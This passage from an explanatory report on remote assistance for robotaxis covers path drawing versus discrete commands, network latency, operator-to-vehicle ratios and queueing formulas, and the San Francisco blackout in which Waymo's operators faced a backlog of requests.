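| What the operator needs to know | That the bay is empty and passing on that side is acceptable | The same, plus the width of the bay, the position of the stretcher and the space beyond the ambulance |
| What the vehicle works out | The whole path and the speed | The exact movement near the points, and the speed |
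| How it can fail | The vehicle refuses to enter the bay or passes too close to the paramedics | The operator misjudges a distance, or the paramedics move into the path |
| If the lane beyond fills up | The vehicle can wait before entering the bay, if it predicts that it will get stuck | The vehicle may follow the path and get stuck in the bay |

The drawn path is better here if the paramedics stay where they are. An operator recognises at once that people handling a stretcher need more room than a parked car, and can draw the path to give them that room. If the paramedics are walking back and forth, a path that left them plenty of room when the operator drew it may soon be too tight.

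The operator could also mark the area around the stretcher as an obstacle and then tap "Bypass from Right". The vehicle would keep out of that area but could still change its path as people moved. This takes fewer actions than placing five points and does not require the operator to judge the width of the bay. The vehicle would still need permission to use the bay.

### Whether operators need both

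Tener and Lanir conclude that operators should have both methods, because choosing "Turn Right" is quicker than plotting a turn, but the ambulance scenario requires more flexibility. They based this on reasoning rather than measurement. Their prototype responded only to clicks in predefined areas, so participants could not draw a route freely, and nobody tried the ambulance scenario.

Offering path drawing as well as commands makes sense because the two methods fail for different reasons. A command fails when the vehicle cannot work out the details, while a drawn path fails when the operator gets the details wrong or they change after the path is drawn. Adding path drawing to a station is also cheap, since it needs no wheel or pedals and can use the same screen. The vehicle needs software to check and follow the path, but its own planner already includes much of this.

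It is less clear what operators should use when no command or proposed route fits. *Introducing ROADS* recommends proposed routes as the default and single points as the alternative. Brecht and colleagues leave single points out of their recommended set because proposed routes cover similar problems, and shared control, a form of remote driving, covers the rest. Leaving them out works only for a company that allows remote driving. Most American robotaxi companies do not, so if their operators couldn't mark a path, the companies would have to send someone to fetch a vehicle that had no good routes left to propose.

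A drawn path suits a confusing construction site where nothing is moving, even at a company that allows remote driving, because the operator can spend 20 seconds on it without the plan going out of date. It is still unknown how often operators need to draw a path, but Tener and Lanir plan to record which commands people use in their upcoming experiment.

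## How much delay matters

One-way latency is the time a signal takes to travel in one direction between the vehicle and the operator. Latency affects every correction a remote driver makes, but with a discrete command it affects only the operator's decision about what to send. An extra fifth of a second can make a remotely driven car hard to steer, whereas an operator can spend 20 seconds marking a path past a quiet construction site without causing harm.

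### Old pictures and late corrections

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, describe driving over a network with two equations:

u_t = π(I_{t−τv}) and x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_{t−τc}).

Here *I* is the camera image, *u* is the steering and speed input, and *x* is the vehicle's position and motion. The video delay is τv and the control delay is τc. The first equation describes the driver (π) responding to a delayed image, and the second describes the vehicle responding to a delayed input.

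Suppose the car drifts left. The driver steers right, sees no change yet and steers further. By the time the video shows the car straightening, it is already heading too far right, and the driver overcorrects to the left. A longer delay makes these swings larger, until the car leaves its lane.

The distance a vehicle travels before its latest picture reaches the operator is its speed multiplied by the latency.

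| Speed | 150 ms | 250 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (0.9 m/s) | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 0.7 m | 1.1 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 2.0 m | 3.4 m |

The return signal adds an equal delay. If a pedestrian steps in front of a car travelling at 30 mph and the remote driver takes one second to react, a latency of 250 ms each way means that the brakes respond after 1.5 seconds. By then the car has travelled 20 metres, 6.7 of them because of the network delay. A vehicle carrying out a discrete command such as "bypass from left" detects the pedestrian with its own sensors and brakes without waiting for the network.

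A command has a different weakness, because the operator chose it using a picture that is out of date when the command arrives:

age of the picture = latency up + decision time + latency down.

If an operator takes five seconds to decide and latency is 250 ms each way, the picture the operator acted on is 5.5 seconds old when the command reaches the vehicle. Cutting latency to 150 ms each way would save only 0.2 seconds, a fifth of what the operator would save by deciding one second sooner. Time spent waiting for a free operator doesn't add to the picture's age, because the operator sees live video on connecting.

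A 5.5-second delay is harmless for a taxi stopped behind a fallen tree, because the tree doesn't move. At a busy junction, a car approaching at 50 km/h travels 76 metres in that time, so a gap that looked safe may have closed.

The operator can reduce this risk by looking again just before tapping. Video keeps arriving during the decision, so what the operator sees in that last look will be about half a second old, plus the time the tap takes, when the command reaches the vehicle. The full 5.5-second delay applies to anything the operator noticed at the start and did not check again.

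### What experiments show about remote driving

The best-known threshold, 300 ms, comes from a 2019 simulator experiment by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, who tested delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, the 150 ms delay did not significantly worsen driving, but the 300 ms delay clearly did, especially in complex tasks such as one with pylons. People often coped with 300 ms in simpler or slower tasks. In the 2019 slides *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier gave 250 ms as the maximum latency but described 300 ms as tolerable.

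Later experiments also found problems at a few hundred milliseconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people controlling a mobile robot began to slow down significantly at delays between 200 and 300 ms, and became less accurate as the delay grew. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports tests of a small vehicle on a real wireless network. With a delay of 500 ms and a speed of only 1.2 metres per second, its inner wheel crossed the lane border by 15 cm on a banked road. Errors were much smaller when software assisted the operator, so better control software can prevent some of the harm from delay.

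Khalil and Kwon measured the effect of delay by having lane-keeping software, rather than a human, drive a simulated car at about 30 km/h using delayed video. They did 30 runs for each combination of delays. The delays below are the medians they measured, including the 62 ms their video link took with no added delay.

| Video delay | Control delay | Sum | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | about 9 ms | 71 ms | 100% |
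| 136 ms | about 9 ms | 145 ms | 93% |
| 211 ms | about 9 ms | 220 ms | 50% |
| 287 ms | about 9 ms | 296 ms | 37% |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 294 ms | 30% |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 395 ms | 10% |

The biggest drop came between 136 and 211 ms of video delay. The fourth and fifth rows have almost the same total delay, split differently between video and control, and the car completed 11 of the 30 runs in the fourth and nine in the fifth. This suggests that the total delay matters more than its direction. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues report a similar finding from a 2006 study of remotely controlled ground vehicles, in which the direction of the delay made no difference.

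These percentages do not predict how people would perform. The software had fixed settings and did not compensate for the delay, whereas a person can slow down or learn to steer earlier. The simulation also had no other traffic, and real traffic could make a given delay more dangerous.

The simulator study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found smaller effects. Their system took about 413 ms to show the result of a steering input, and they added 100 or 300 ms to that. With the longer delay, drivers reversed the direction of the wheel significantly more often. They also crashed 2.29 times as often, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra delay caused more crashes. The total delay was above 300 ms in every drive, so the experiment also cannot show at what delay harm begins.

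The study's strongest evidence of strain is a rise in heart rate of about 12 beats per minute with the longer delay, but the same table reports a longer interval between heartbeats, which would mean a slower heart rate. Until the researchers explain this discrepancy, the extra steering corrections are better evidence that delay made the task harder.

The vehicle itself also adds delay. In a test with a real vehicle, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the vehicle usually responded quickly to steering commands but could take up to 750 ms, including the time the steering system needed to move. At 20 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres in that time. The researchers considered their system safe only below that speed. A company that quotes a network latency of 150 ms has therefore not shown that its vehicles would respond to a remote driver that quickly.

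### What the companies reported

In its February letter, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the companies how long it takes, on average and at worst, for a person to begin helping after a vehicle requests help, and for the vehicle to carry out the person's input. These times would show much of the delay that the operator and vehicle add. Most of the companies that gave figures reported only network latency. Waymo also said that its vehicles receive an answer, on average, within "a matter of seconds".

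The last column below adds five seconds of decision time to the latencies published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Where a company gave only one figure, the calculation uses it for both directions.

| Company | One-way latency | Age of picture when a command arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | Median 150 ms | 5.3 s |
| Waymo, overseas centres | Median 250 ms | 5.5 s |
| May Mobility | Usually 100 to 140 ms | 5.2 to 5.3 s |
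| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.0 s |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 5.4 s |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | 5.4 s |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 5.7 s |
| Aurora | None given | – |
| Tesla | None given | – |

Although the latencies differ by a factor of five, the ages differ by less than a second. The figures are not directly comparable, since some are medians or usual ranges and others are worst cases. Motional's imbalance probably exists because video contains far more data than a command. The small vehicle in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* had a similar imbalance, with about 300 ms up and 100 ms down.

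Tesla's missing latency figure matters most, because its operators may drive a vehicle directly at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a latency of 250 ms each way would make the vehicle travel an extra 2.2 metres before the brakes respond. Aurora's operators cannot drive its trucks, and Interiano replied that a truck should remain safe even if nobody answers its request.

Waymo and Markey's office disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo wrote in its letter that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency, and concluded that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network. Markey's office replied that the overseas latency is two-thirds higher. Distance would account for more than half of the extra 100 ms, because a signal needs nearly 60 ms to cover the roughly 11,500 km between the Philippines and California through optical fibre. But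 even with an extra 100 ms each way, the picture an operator acted on is only 0.2 seconds older when the command reaches the car.

### Whether these figures show serious risks

Markey's office concluded that the companies' average latencies, which ranged from 100 to at least 300 ms, expose "serious risks" in their remote operations. In the same finding, it said that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. Without such a limit, the range does not show that any of the companies is unsafe.

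The only threshold in the finding is for remote driving, and the office's description of it became stronger. In its February letter, the office wrote that a delay of 300 ms "can reduce driving performance", which is close to what Neumeier and colleagues found. In March, it cited the same experiment as suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving "dangerous". Neither statement applies directly to a vehicle that steers and brakes by itself.

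The office also argued that every millisecond counts, because a dangerous situation can arise within tenths of a second. But Waymo said in its letter that it does not design its requests to help vehicles avoid collisions in real time. If a vehicle did need an operator to avoid a collision, cutting latency would hardly help, because a decision that takes several seconds would still come too late.

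Nobody has shown that 500 ms is safe for remote assistance. The companies described how they designed their systems to behave but published no tests of commands at different latencies. A useful experiment would have operators choose commands while the scene changed, then count how many commands were wrong by the time they arrived. The acceptable delay probably depends on the command. An extra 300 ms hardly matters for "reroute", but it could matter a great deal for a "progress slowly" button that the operator must release to stop the vehicle.

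Senator Edward J. Markey plans to introduce legislation that would set a latency standard for vehicles and their remote operators, according to a press release from his office. A single limit in milliseconds would suit remote driving better than commands, because it would ignore the time an operator takes to decide. A rule for commands could instead limit the age of the picture the operator bases the decision on.

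Restricting where operators work would also do little to reduce delay, since Waymo's overseas centres add only about 0.2 seconds per command. According to the California State Senate, the June version of state bill SB 1246 required remote assistants for commercial autonomous vehicles to be in the United States. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 30. Lawmakers may have other good reasons to want operators who hold a local licence and work under US law.

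### When the delay keeps changing

A remote driver can adjust to a steady delay by steering a little earlier, but this is harder when the delay keeps changing. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which small, stable delays disrupted remote operation less than highly variable ones. The evidence is mixed, though, because variable latency did not consistently worsen driving in the 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues.

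Latency on mobile networks varies. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite urban tests in the United States with an average latency of 82 ms and a standard deviation of about 30 ms, and a separate study that recorded values up to 358 ms. Software can even out the variation by holding back pictures that arrive early. If pictures take between 80 and 250 ms to arrive, showing each one 250 ms after it left the vehicle makes the delay steady, but most pictures then appear later than necessary. Wolf and colleagues mention that displays can also help a remote driver by showing the vehicle's predicted position.

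Delaying the video matters very little for a discrete command, since a few tenths of a second is short compared with the time the operator takes to decide. A control centre could also accept a longer delay in exchange for a sharper picture. In the study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, drivers with 300 ms of added delay and the better of two video settings kept within 2 km/h of their best-case average speed. The researchers could not show this for the same delay with poor video. An operator deciding whether an object is a rock or a plastic bag may gain more from a clearer picture than from an earlier one.

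### Commands that arrive too late

If each command has an expiry time, a vehicle can reject commands that are out of date. May Mobility states in its letter that its system prevents vehicles from executing "expired or unauthorized commands". The statement appears in a passage about cybersecurity, so the check may be meant mainly to stop an attacker from resending an old command, but it could also block a command that the network has delayed.

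To set an expiry time, the vehicle needs the age of the picture the operator saw. Khalil and Kwon's test system embeds the sending time in each video frame and synchronises the clocks at both ends. A control centre could send that time back with the command. It would be safer to use the frame on screen when the operator opened the menu than the one on screen when the operator tapped, because the later frame would account for the network delay but not the time spent thinking.

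The expiry time would have to suit the scene. At the fallen tree, a command could remain valid for a minute. If a gap in traffic stays open for three seconds, its command must expire within three seconds, so an operator who needs five seconds to decide could never send one in time. A command is therefore useful only if

latency up + decision time + latency down < time for which the decision stays right.

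For most commands, the best way to meet this requirement is to make the decision stay correct for longer, for instance by adding "when the lane is clear" to "bypass from left". This can help much more than a faster network, provided the vehicle can tell when the lane is clear.

Vehicles can also check a command again before acting on it. According to Motional's letter, its vehicles assess their surroundings when they carry out a command and will not proceed if, for example, an object is in the planned path. Waymo's vehicles keep validating a suggestion while they communicate with the operator. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis would not act on guidance based on an outdated picture if the guidance conflicts with reality or poses a safety risk.

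A final check works well if a van has moved into the taxi's path, because the sensors can detect the van. It works less well if the road is still clear but the taxi should no longer proceed. Suppose a police officer waves a taxi forward, the operator taps "continue", and the officer then raises a hand to stop it. If the taxi requested help because it could not read the officer's signals, its final check may miss the new signal too. A short expiry time on the command would help, because it does not require the vehicle to understand what has changed.

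Markey's office suggested that outdated images might have contributed to a Waymo vehicle illegally passing a school bus on an operator's advice, but gave no evidence that they did.

### When the connection fails

Losing the connection is more dangerous during remote driving because the vehicle loses its driver while moving. At 10 mph, it travels 4.5 metres for every second it takes to react. It must detect that inputs have stopped arriving and then stop safely by itself, even if the person was driving because the automation could not. Tesla's low speed limit reduces this danger. According to Tesla's letter, direct control can also begin only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system checks the connection quality before accepting commands.

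A vehicle that has received a complete command can carry on without the operator. If the connection fails while the taxi is passing the fallen tree, it is usually safest to finish the manoeuvre, since stopping would leave the taxi in the oncoming lane. If the operator is instead holding down a "progress slowly" button, the vehicle should stop when the signal disappears, because it cannot distinguish a lost connection from a released button.

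The companies' plans for a lost connection rely on the automated driving system. Waymo says its vehicles can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's vehicles move to a safe position or stay in one, and Nuro's automatically reach a safe state. If one centre has an outage, Waymo also transfers its work to another, but this helps only if the vehicle still has a signal.

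Markey's office pointed out that these plans assume the vehicle can reach safety without guidance. This objection is stronger than the one about milliseconds, because the vehicle may have requested help after failing to find a way to move. A taxi that loses its connection behind a fallen tree can wait, though its passenger will be delayed. But if it has stopped on a railway crossing, the operator can't send a command or drive it away until the connection returns, and Motional's last resort of sending staff to the vehicle may take too long.

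## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

A stuck vehicle can wait for minutes if every operator is busy, whereas network delay adds only a fraction of a second to an assistance request. The wait depends on how many vehicles share an operator, how often they request help, and the handling time, which is how long the operator spends on each request, including any time spent watching the vehicle after the command. Supporters of discrete commands expect them to shorten the handling time, so that each operator can supervise more vehicles.

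### Three ratios that sound alike

A phrase such as "one operator for 40 vehicles" can refer to staffing, to monitoring or to solving problems.

On February 17, 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any given time, a staffing ratio of roughly 43 vehicles per operator. Some of the vehicles would have been charging or parked, and some of the 70 people belong to the team that handles crashes. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, which comes to about ten vehicles per employee.

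Monitoring refers to how many vehicles an operator watches at once. Waymo's operators watch none between requests, whereas an operator in a truck control room may watch ten. Problem solving refers to how many requests an operator handles at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, operators handled up to four. One person may well be able to serve 43 vehicles that seldom need help, even though nobody could follow 43 live videos.

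No jurisdiction required one operator per vehicle when *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) appeared. Companies have little reason to choose that ratio themselves, since it would save money only if the operators earned less than drivers in the vehicles, as the paper points out.

Even remote driving doesn't need one operator per vehicle. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled trucks that people drive remotely for the whole trip. When one truck stood idle, its driver switched to another that was ready to leave, so the company needed fewer drivers than trucks. Having fewer operators than vehicles therefore doesn't prove that a company relies on commands.

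### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study teams of people and robots call the number of robots one person can control the "fan-out". Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give a formula that amounts to

vehicles = (time between requests ÷ handling time) + 1.

The time between requests is how long a vehicle drives without help. If that is 20 minutes and each request takes 40 seconds, the operator can help 30 other vehicles before the first one needs help again. The "+ 1" counts that first vehicle.

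The handling times below are illustrations, since no company has published its own in enough detail.

| What the operator does | Handling time | Vehicles, with a request every 20 minutes | Vehicles, with a request every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a command and moves on | 40 s | 31 | 181 |
| Sends a command and watches for 60 s | 100 s | 13 | 73 |
| Drives the vehicle for 3 minutes | 180 s | about 8 | 41 |

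One minute of watching more than halves the number of vehicles an operator can serve. How often vehicles request help matters just as much. If each vehicle needed help only every two hours, an operator who handled every request by driving the vehicle remotely could serve 41 vehicles, almost the same as Waymo's staffing ratio. A company can therefore reach a high ratio by using quick commands or by building vehicles that rarely get stuck, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratio alone.

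A fleet that needs both methods falls in between. In the two imaginary fleets described earlier, commands resolved 91 and 28 percent of requests. If each remaining request took three minutes of remote driving, average handling times would be about 53 and 141 seconds. With each vehicle making a request every 20 minutes, one operator could serve about 24 vehicles in the first fleet and nine in the second.

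### Whether commands save the operator time

Sending a command takes a second or two, but it is a small part of the work. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, divided the time a person spends on a robot into four parts. As Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, describe them, the person has to:

1. check the robots and pick the one that needs attention
2. recall or work out what that robot was doing
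3. analyse the problem and plan a solution
4. express the solution as a command

The last part was minor in their experience with several robots. A menu of discrete commands shortens that part, and sensible suggestions from the vehicle may shorten the planning.

Suppose an operator takes 30 seconds to understand the scene and 10 to choose and send a command, and the vehicle then takes 60 to get past the obstacle. An operator who watches to the end spends 100 seconds. A remote driver who also takes 30 seconds to understand the scene and 60 to drive past would spend 90, so the command saves no time. It saves a lot if remote driving takes three minutes, as in the table, but the remotely driven runs near Aachen averaged only 57 seconds.

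Most of the saving therefore depends on whether the operator can stop watching once the vehicle has accepted the command. In Tener and Lanir's 2024 design, the operator watches to the end, whereas Waymo's operators typically return to the shared pool within seconds.

If time were the only concern, operators should rarely watch. Suppose that an operator sends commands and moves on, and that a fraction *f* of them fail and lead to another 40-second request. The average time per problem is then

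40 ÷ (1 − *f*) seconds.

This stays below 100 seconds until *f* reaches 0.6, so watching for a minute would save time only if more than 60 percent of unwatched commands failed and watching prevented every failure. The better reason to watch is that a failed command might do harm before the vehicle calls again.

Operators may also keep watching because they don't trust the vehicle. Olsen and Wood first estimated how long their simulated robots could work alone by giving them random goals and timing them until they reached the goal or stopped making progress. These times were much longer than people left the robots alone in practice. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and often gave robots shorter tasks than the robots could manage. A robot can therefore be working on its own and still take up all of a person's attention.

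*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out formulas predicted too many robots per person, and the study attributes the error to the gap between those two times. Better software would therefore let each operator supervise more vehicles only to the extent that operators relied on it. An operator who believes a taxi may stop halfway around a fallen tree will watch it, even if it succeeds every time.

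### What limits a person with several vehicles

The fan-out formula describes an operator who is never idle while a vehicle needs help, always attends to the right one, and receives requests one after another without overlap. Nehme and Cummings write that these assumptions cannot hold. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so requests form a queue. A vehicle may also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help. Their corrected formula adds both delays to the handling time:

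vehicles = time between requests ÷ (handling time + time in the queue + time before anyone notices) + 1.

If the two delays add 40 seconds to a 40-second request, an operator can serve 16 vehicles instead of 31.

Operators can take a long time to notice a problem even when they have little to do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, studied a highly automated system in which people stepped in only for exceptions. Lost situation awareness reduced the number of vehicles per operator by 36 percent, compared with a calculation that left out waiting. The same reduction would bring 31 vehicles down to 20. But a robotaxi that calls for help and is connected immediately to a free operator should lose less time this way than a vehicle whose problem the operator has to spot.

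A Swedish experiment, *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), more closely resembled the work of a road vehicle control room. In it, 15 employees of the truck manufacturer Scania supervised ten simulated trucks travelling between two depots. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and respond to alerts. After about 15 minutes of introduction and practice, they worked for roughly an hour and a half while describing their thoughts aloud.

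The researchers planned five events, which called for different kinds of help:

| Event | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Roadworks delay some trucks | Nothing |
| A bathtub blocks part of the road | Let the truck cross the side line |
| A sensor fails | Order a safe stop |
| The sensors cannot confirm that a puddle is safe | Drive through it remotely |
| A truck needs to reach a loading bay | Drive it there remotely |

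Discrete commands were enough for the bathtub and the failed sensor. To drive, participants had to move to a second desk with a wheel and pedals, where they had a narrow view and could not easily see the other camera pictures. An operator at that desk would also struggle to keep up with the other nine trucks.

Several participants missed alerts. Each alert appeared at the top of the screen with a sound and disappeared after a few seconds, though it stayed in two lists. Participants wanted the system to rank alerts so they would know when to drop one task for another. Andersson and colleagues add that the ranking should reflect each problem's effect on the whole operation, because a truck stuck at a depot entrance soon holds up several others.

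Several participants said they could monitor ten trucks if nothing else was happening, but some worried about several trucks having problems at once. Others thought the job would become boring, and a few were already bored. An operator may have too little to do while ten trucks run normally and too much a few minutes later when three are stuck, so a "manageable" average workload would hide both problems.

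Participants described switching between monitoring, assisting and driving as a natural part of the job, although Andersson and colleagues had expected them to find it tiring. The effort went into solving the problems. Despite an apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the work on robots, in which Nehme and Cummings and others count the time a person needs to reorient after each switch. Andersson and colleagues asked people how the work felt and did not report how long each switch took. Their participants also moved between tasks within one small fleet on one familiar route, whereas an operator who helps a taxi in Phoenix and then one in San Francisco has to learn a new street each time.

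This suggests a trade-off between monitoring a few vehicles and answering requests from many. Someone who has been watching ten trucks may already know why one has stopped, but may also be bored and miss the alert. An operator who answers requests from many vehicles starts with no knowledge of the scene, but gets a clear signal that one of them needs help. Commands suit such an operator well if the vehicle can report what is wrong, since the report supplies some of the missing knowledge.

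The ten-truck study does not establish that one operator can safely supervise ten trucks. Andersson and colleagues chose that number in advance, did not compare it with five or twenty, and mostly recruited people who develop such systems.

### Sharing requests among a team

A centre that pools its operators can keep waits short without keeping everyone busy. Call centre planners estimate these waits with a formula known as Erlang C. Let *c* be the number of operators on duty and *a* the average number who are busy, which equals the requests per second multiplied by the handling time in seconds. Then

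chance of waiting = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a), and

mean wait = chance of waiting × handling time ÷ (c − a).

With two operators who are each busy half the time, *a* and B are both 1. The chance of waiting is 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or a third. At 40 seconds per request, the mean wait is a third of 40, or about 13 seconds.

| Operators, each busy half the time | Vehicles, with a request every 20 minutes | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
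|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 15 | 50% | 40 s |
| 2 | about 31 | 33% | 13 s |
| 4 | about 62 | 17% | 3.5 s |
| 70 | about 1,085 | Less than one in a million | Almost none |

Two operators can comfortably supervise 31 vehicles. According to the fan-out formula, one operator could supervise all 31, but would have no spare time. If the vehicles requested help at random times, they would wait about 2 minutes 40 seconds on average, according to a similar queueing calculation. Fan-out is therefore better treated as an upper limit on vehicles per operator than as a staffing plan.

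Some requests cannot wait even 13 seconds. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) estimates that one remote supervisor could cover 18 to 66 vehicles while watching every highway merge. The estimate is this high because merges are short and infrequent. But it requires merges to follow one another without gaps or delays, and in real traffic they would often overlap. A taxi stuck behind a fallen tree can wait for a supervisor, but a merging car may have to stop at the end of the slip road if nobody is free.

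Large teams handle ordinary variation well, because a few extra requests from one vehicle make little difference to 70 people. Team size does not help if all the vehicles start requesting help twice as often. A team of any size that was busy half the time is then busy all the time, *c* − *a* is zero, and the average queue grows without limit.

Beyond that point, the queue grows quickly. Seventy operators who spend 40 seconds on each request can answer 105 a minute. If 150 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 45 vehicles a minute. After ten minutes, 450 vehicles are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes. The queue cannot exceed the size of the fleet, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send another request, but the waiting vehicles can still block streets.

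Erlang C works for requests that arise independently, such as a fallen tree in one district and a double-parked van in another. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many operators driverless taxis need when requests arrive in groups, if demand is to exceed the number of operators only 0.1 percent of the time. With 1,000 taxis and batches of 500, the centre would need at most one operator per taxi, the same ratio as a driver in every car. A company that planned on one operator per 43 vehicles would have far too few.

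### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and can cross the intersection by themselves. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent an operator a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

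According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and its vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests to operators began to far exceed the usual number, and operators took longer to reply. Some vehicles waited for replies at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking vehicles or recalling them to depots faster than before. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point.

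These were simple requests for permission, which suit commands best. Each took little time to handle, but the centre was still overloaded because one event had caused hundreds of vehicles to need the same answer.

A rough calculation suggests that the time operators spent on each request still mattered. If the vehicles had made all 7,000 crossings within two hours and requested confirmation at each, they would have sent 58 requests a minute. Seventy operators could answer 105 requests a minute if each took 40 seconds, but only 42 if they also spent another 60 seconds watching each vehicle cross. The real figures may have been quite different, because the vehicles requested confirmation at only some of the signals, the 70 operators also serve other cities, and Waymo published the figure of 70 two months later.

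The backlog also affected people trying to reach Waymo by phone. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls took 2 hours 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

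SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending new trips did not clear the streets immediately. The agency warns that its records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency, and that the effects of the vehicles are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

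Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo had only 829 in the area, so many must have stopped more than once. According to Waymo, not all of the stops happened at dark signals, and some were due to congestion or other drivers. An operator's help may not have been necessary every time.

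A queue of stopped vehicles can also create new requests. A quarter of the incidents SFMTA found involved several autonomous vehicles. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have needed to free particular vehicles first. Answering requests in the order they arrive works poorly in that situation. If the taxi at the front of a line has been waiting for one minute and the taxi behind it for three, answering the second taxi first does not get it moving. Someone also has to put a taxi that is blocking an ambulance ahead of both.

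Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that a software failure did not appear to have caused the vehicles to stall, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's explanation partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not adapted them to the size of its current fleet.

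Since then, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as without power so that vehicles there send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the company said at a March hearing that it had created a system for ranking operational problems and given hotline staff more training. Reducing requests is more practical than hiring for the worst day of the year. But the company has prepared for a problem it now knows about, and an earthquake or a mobile network failure could cause different requests. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows.

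In a larger emergency, commands could clear vehicles much faster than remote driving. The 2024 paper on emergency lockdowns considers a case in which 147,000 vehicles request help at once and the United States has only 19,072 remote drivers, or almost eight vehicles per driver. At three minutes of remote driving per vehicle, clearing them all would take about 23 minutes. At 40 seconds per command, it would take about five minutes, if every vehicle could carry out the command and had somewhere to go.

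On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. Dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park in the city, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The vehicles may have had nowhere to go. In a letter quoted in Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that they struggled with the growing crowds and traffic and ended up "immobilized in travel lanes". The mayor also said that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly did not work as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

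Neither the quoted parts of the letter nor Waymo's published reply mentions a backlog of assistance requests. On the street, the event resembled the blackout, but it is not evidence that operators were overloaded again. More operators could not have made room in a traffic jam, and a car with an empty battery needs a tow truck. KQED reports that a city supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, has sent a letter of inquiry about the breakdown. In reply, Waymo could most usefully disclose how many vehicles asked for help that evening and how long they waited.

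### What Waymo's staffing permits

Waymo, like the other six companies, would not tell Senator Markey how often its operators help. At the March hearing, it also declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of operators to vehicles. But the figures it had published two weeks earlier can be used to calculate a worldwide average for that ratio and an upper limit on how often its vehicles could be requesting help.

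Waymo reported in February that its vehicles drove over four million miles a week and provided over 400,000 rides. If its 70 operators were busy half the time and spent 30 seconds on each request, they could answer

70 × 0.5 × 604,800 ÷ 30 = 705,600 requests a week,

where 604,800 is the number of seconds in a week. Dividing four million miles by that number gives one request for every 5.7 miles.

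| Handling time | Most requests a week at half load | Miles per request | Requests per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 705,600 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 s | 211,680 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 180 s | 117,600 | 34 | 0.3 |

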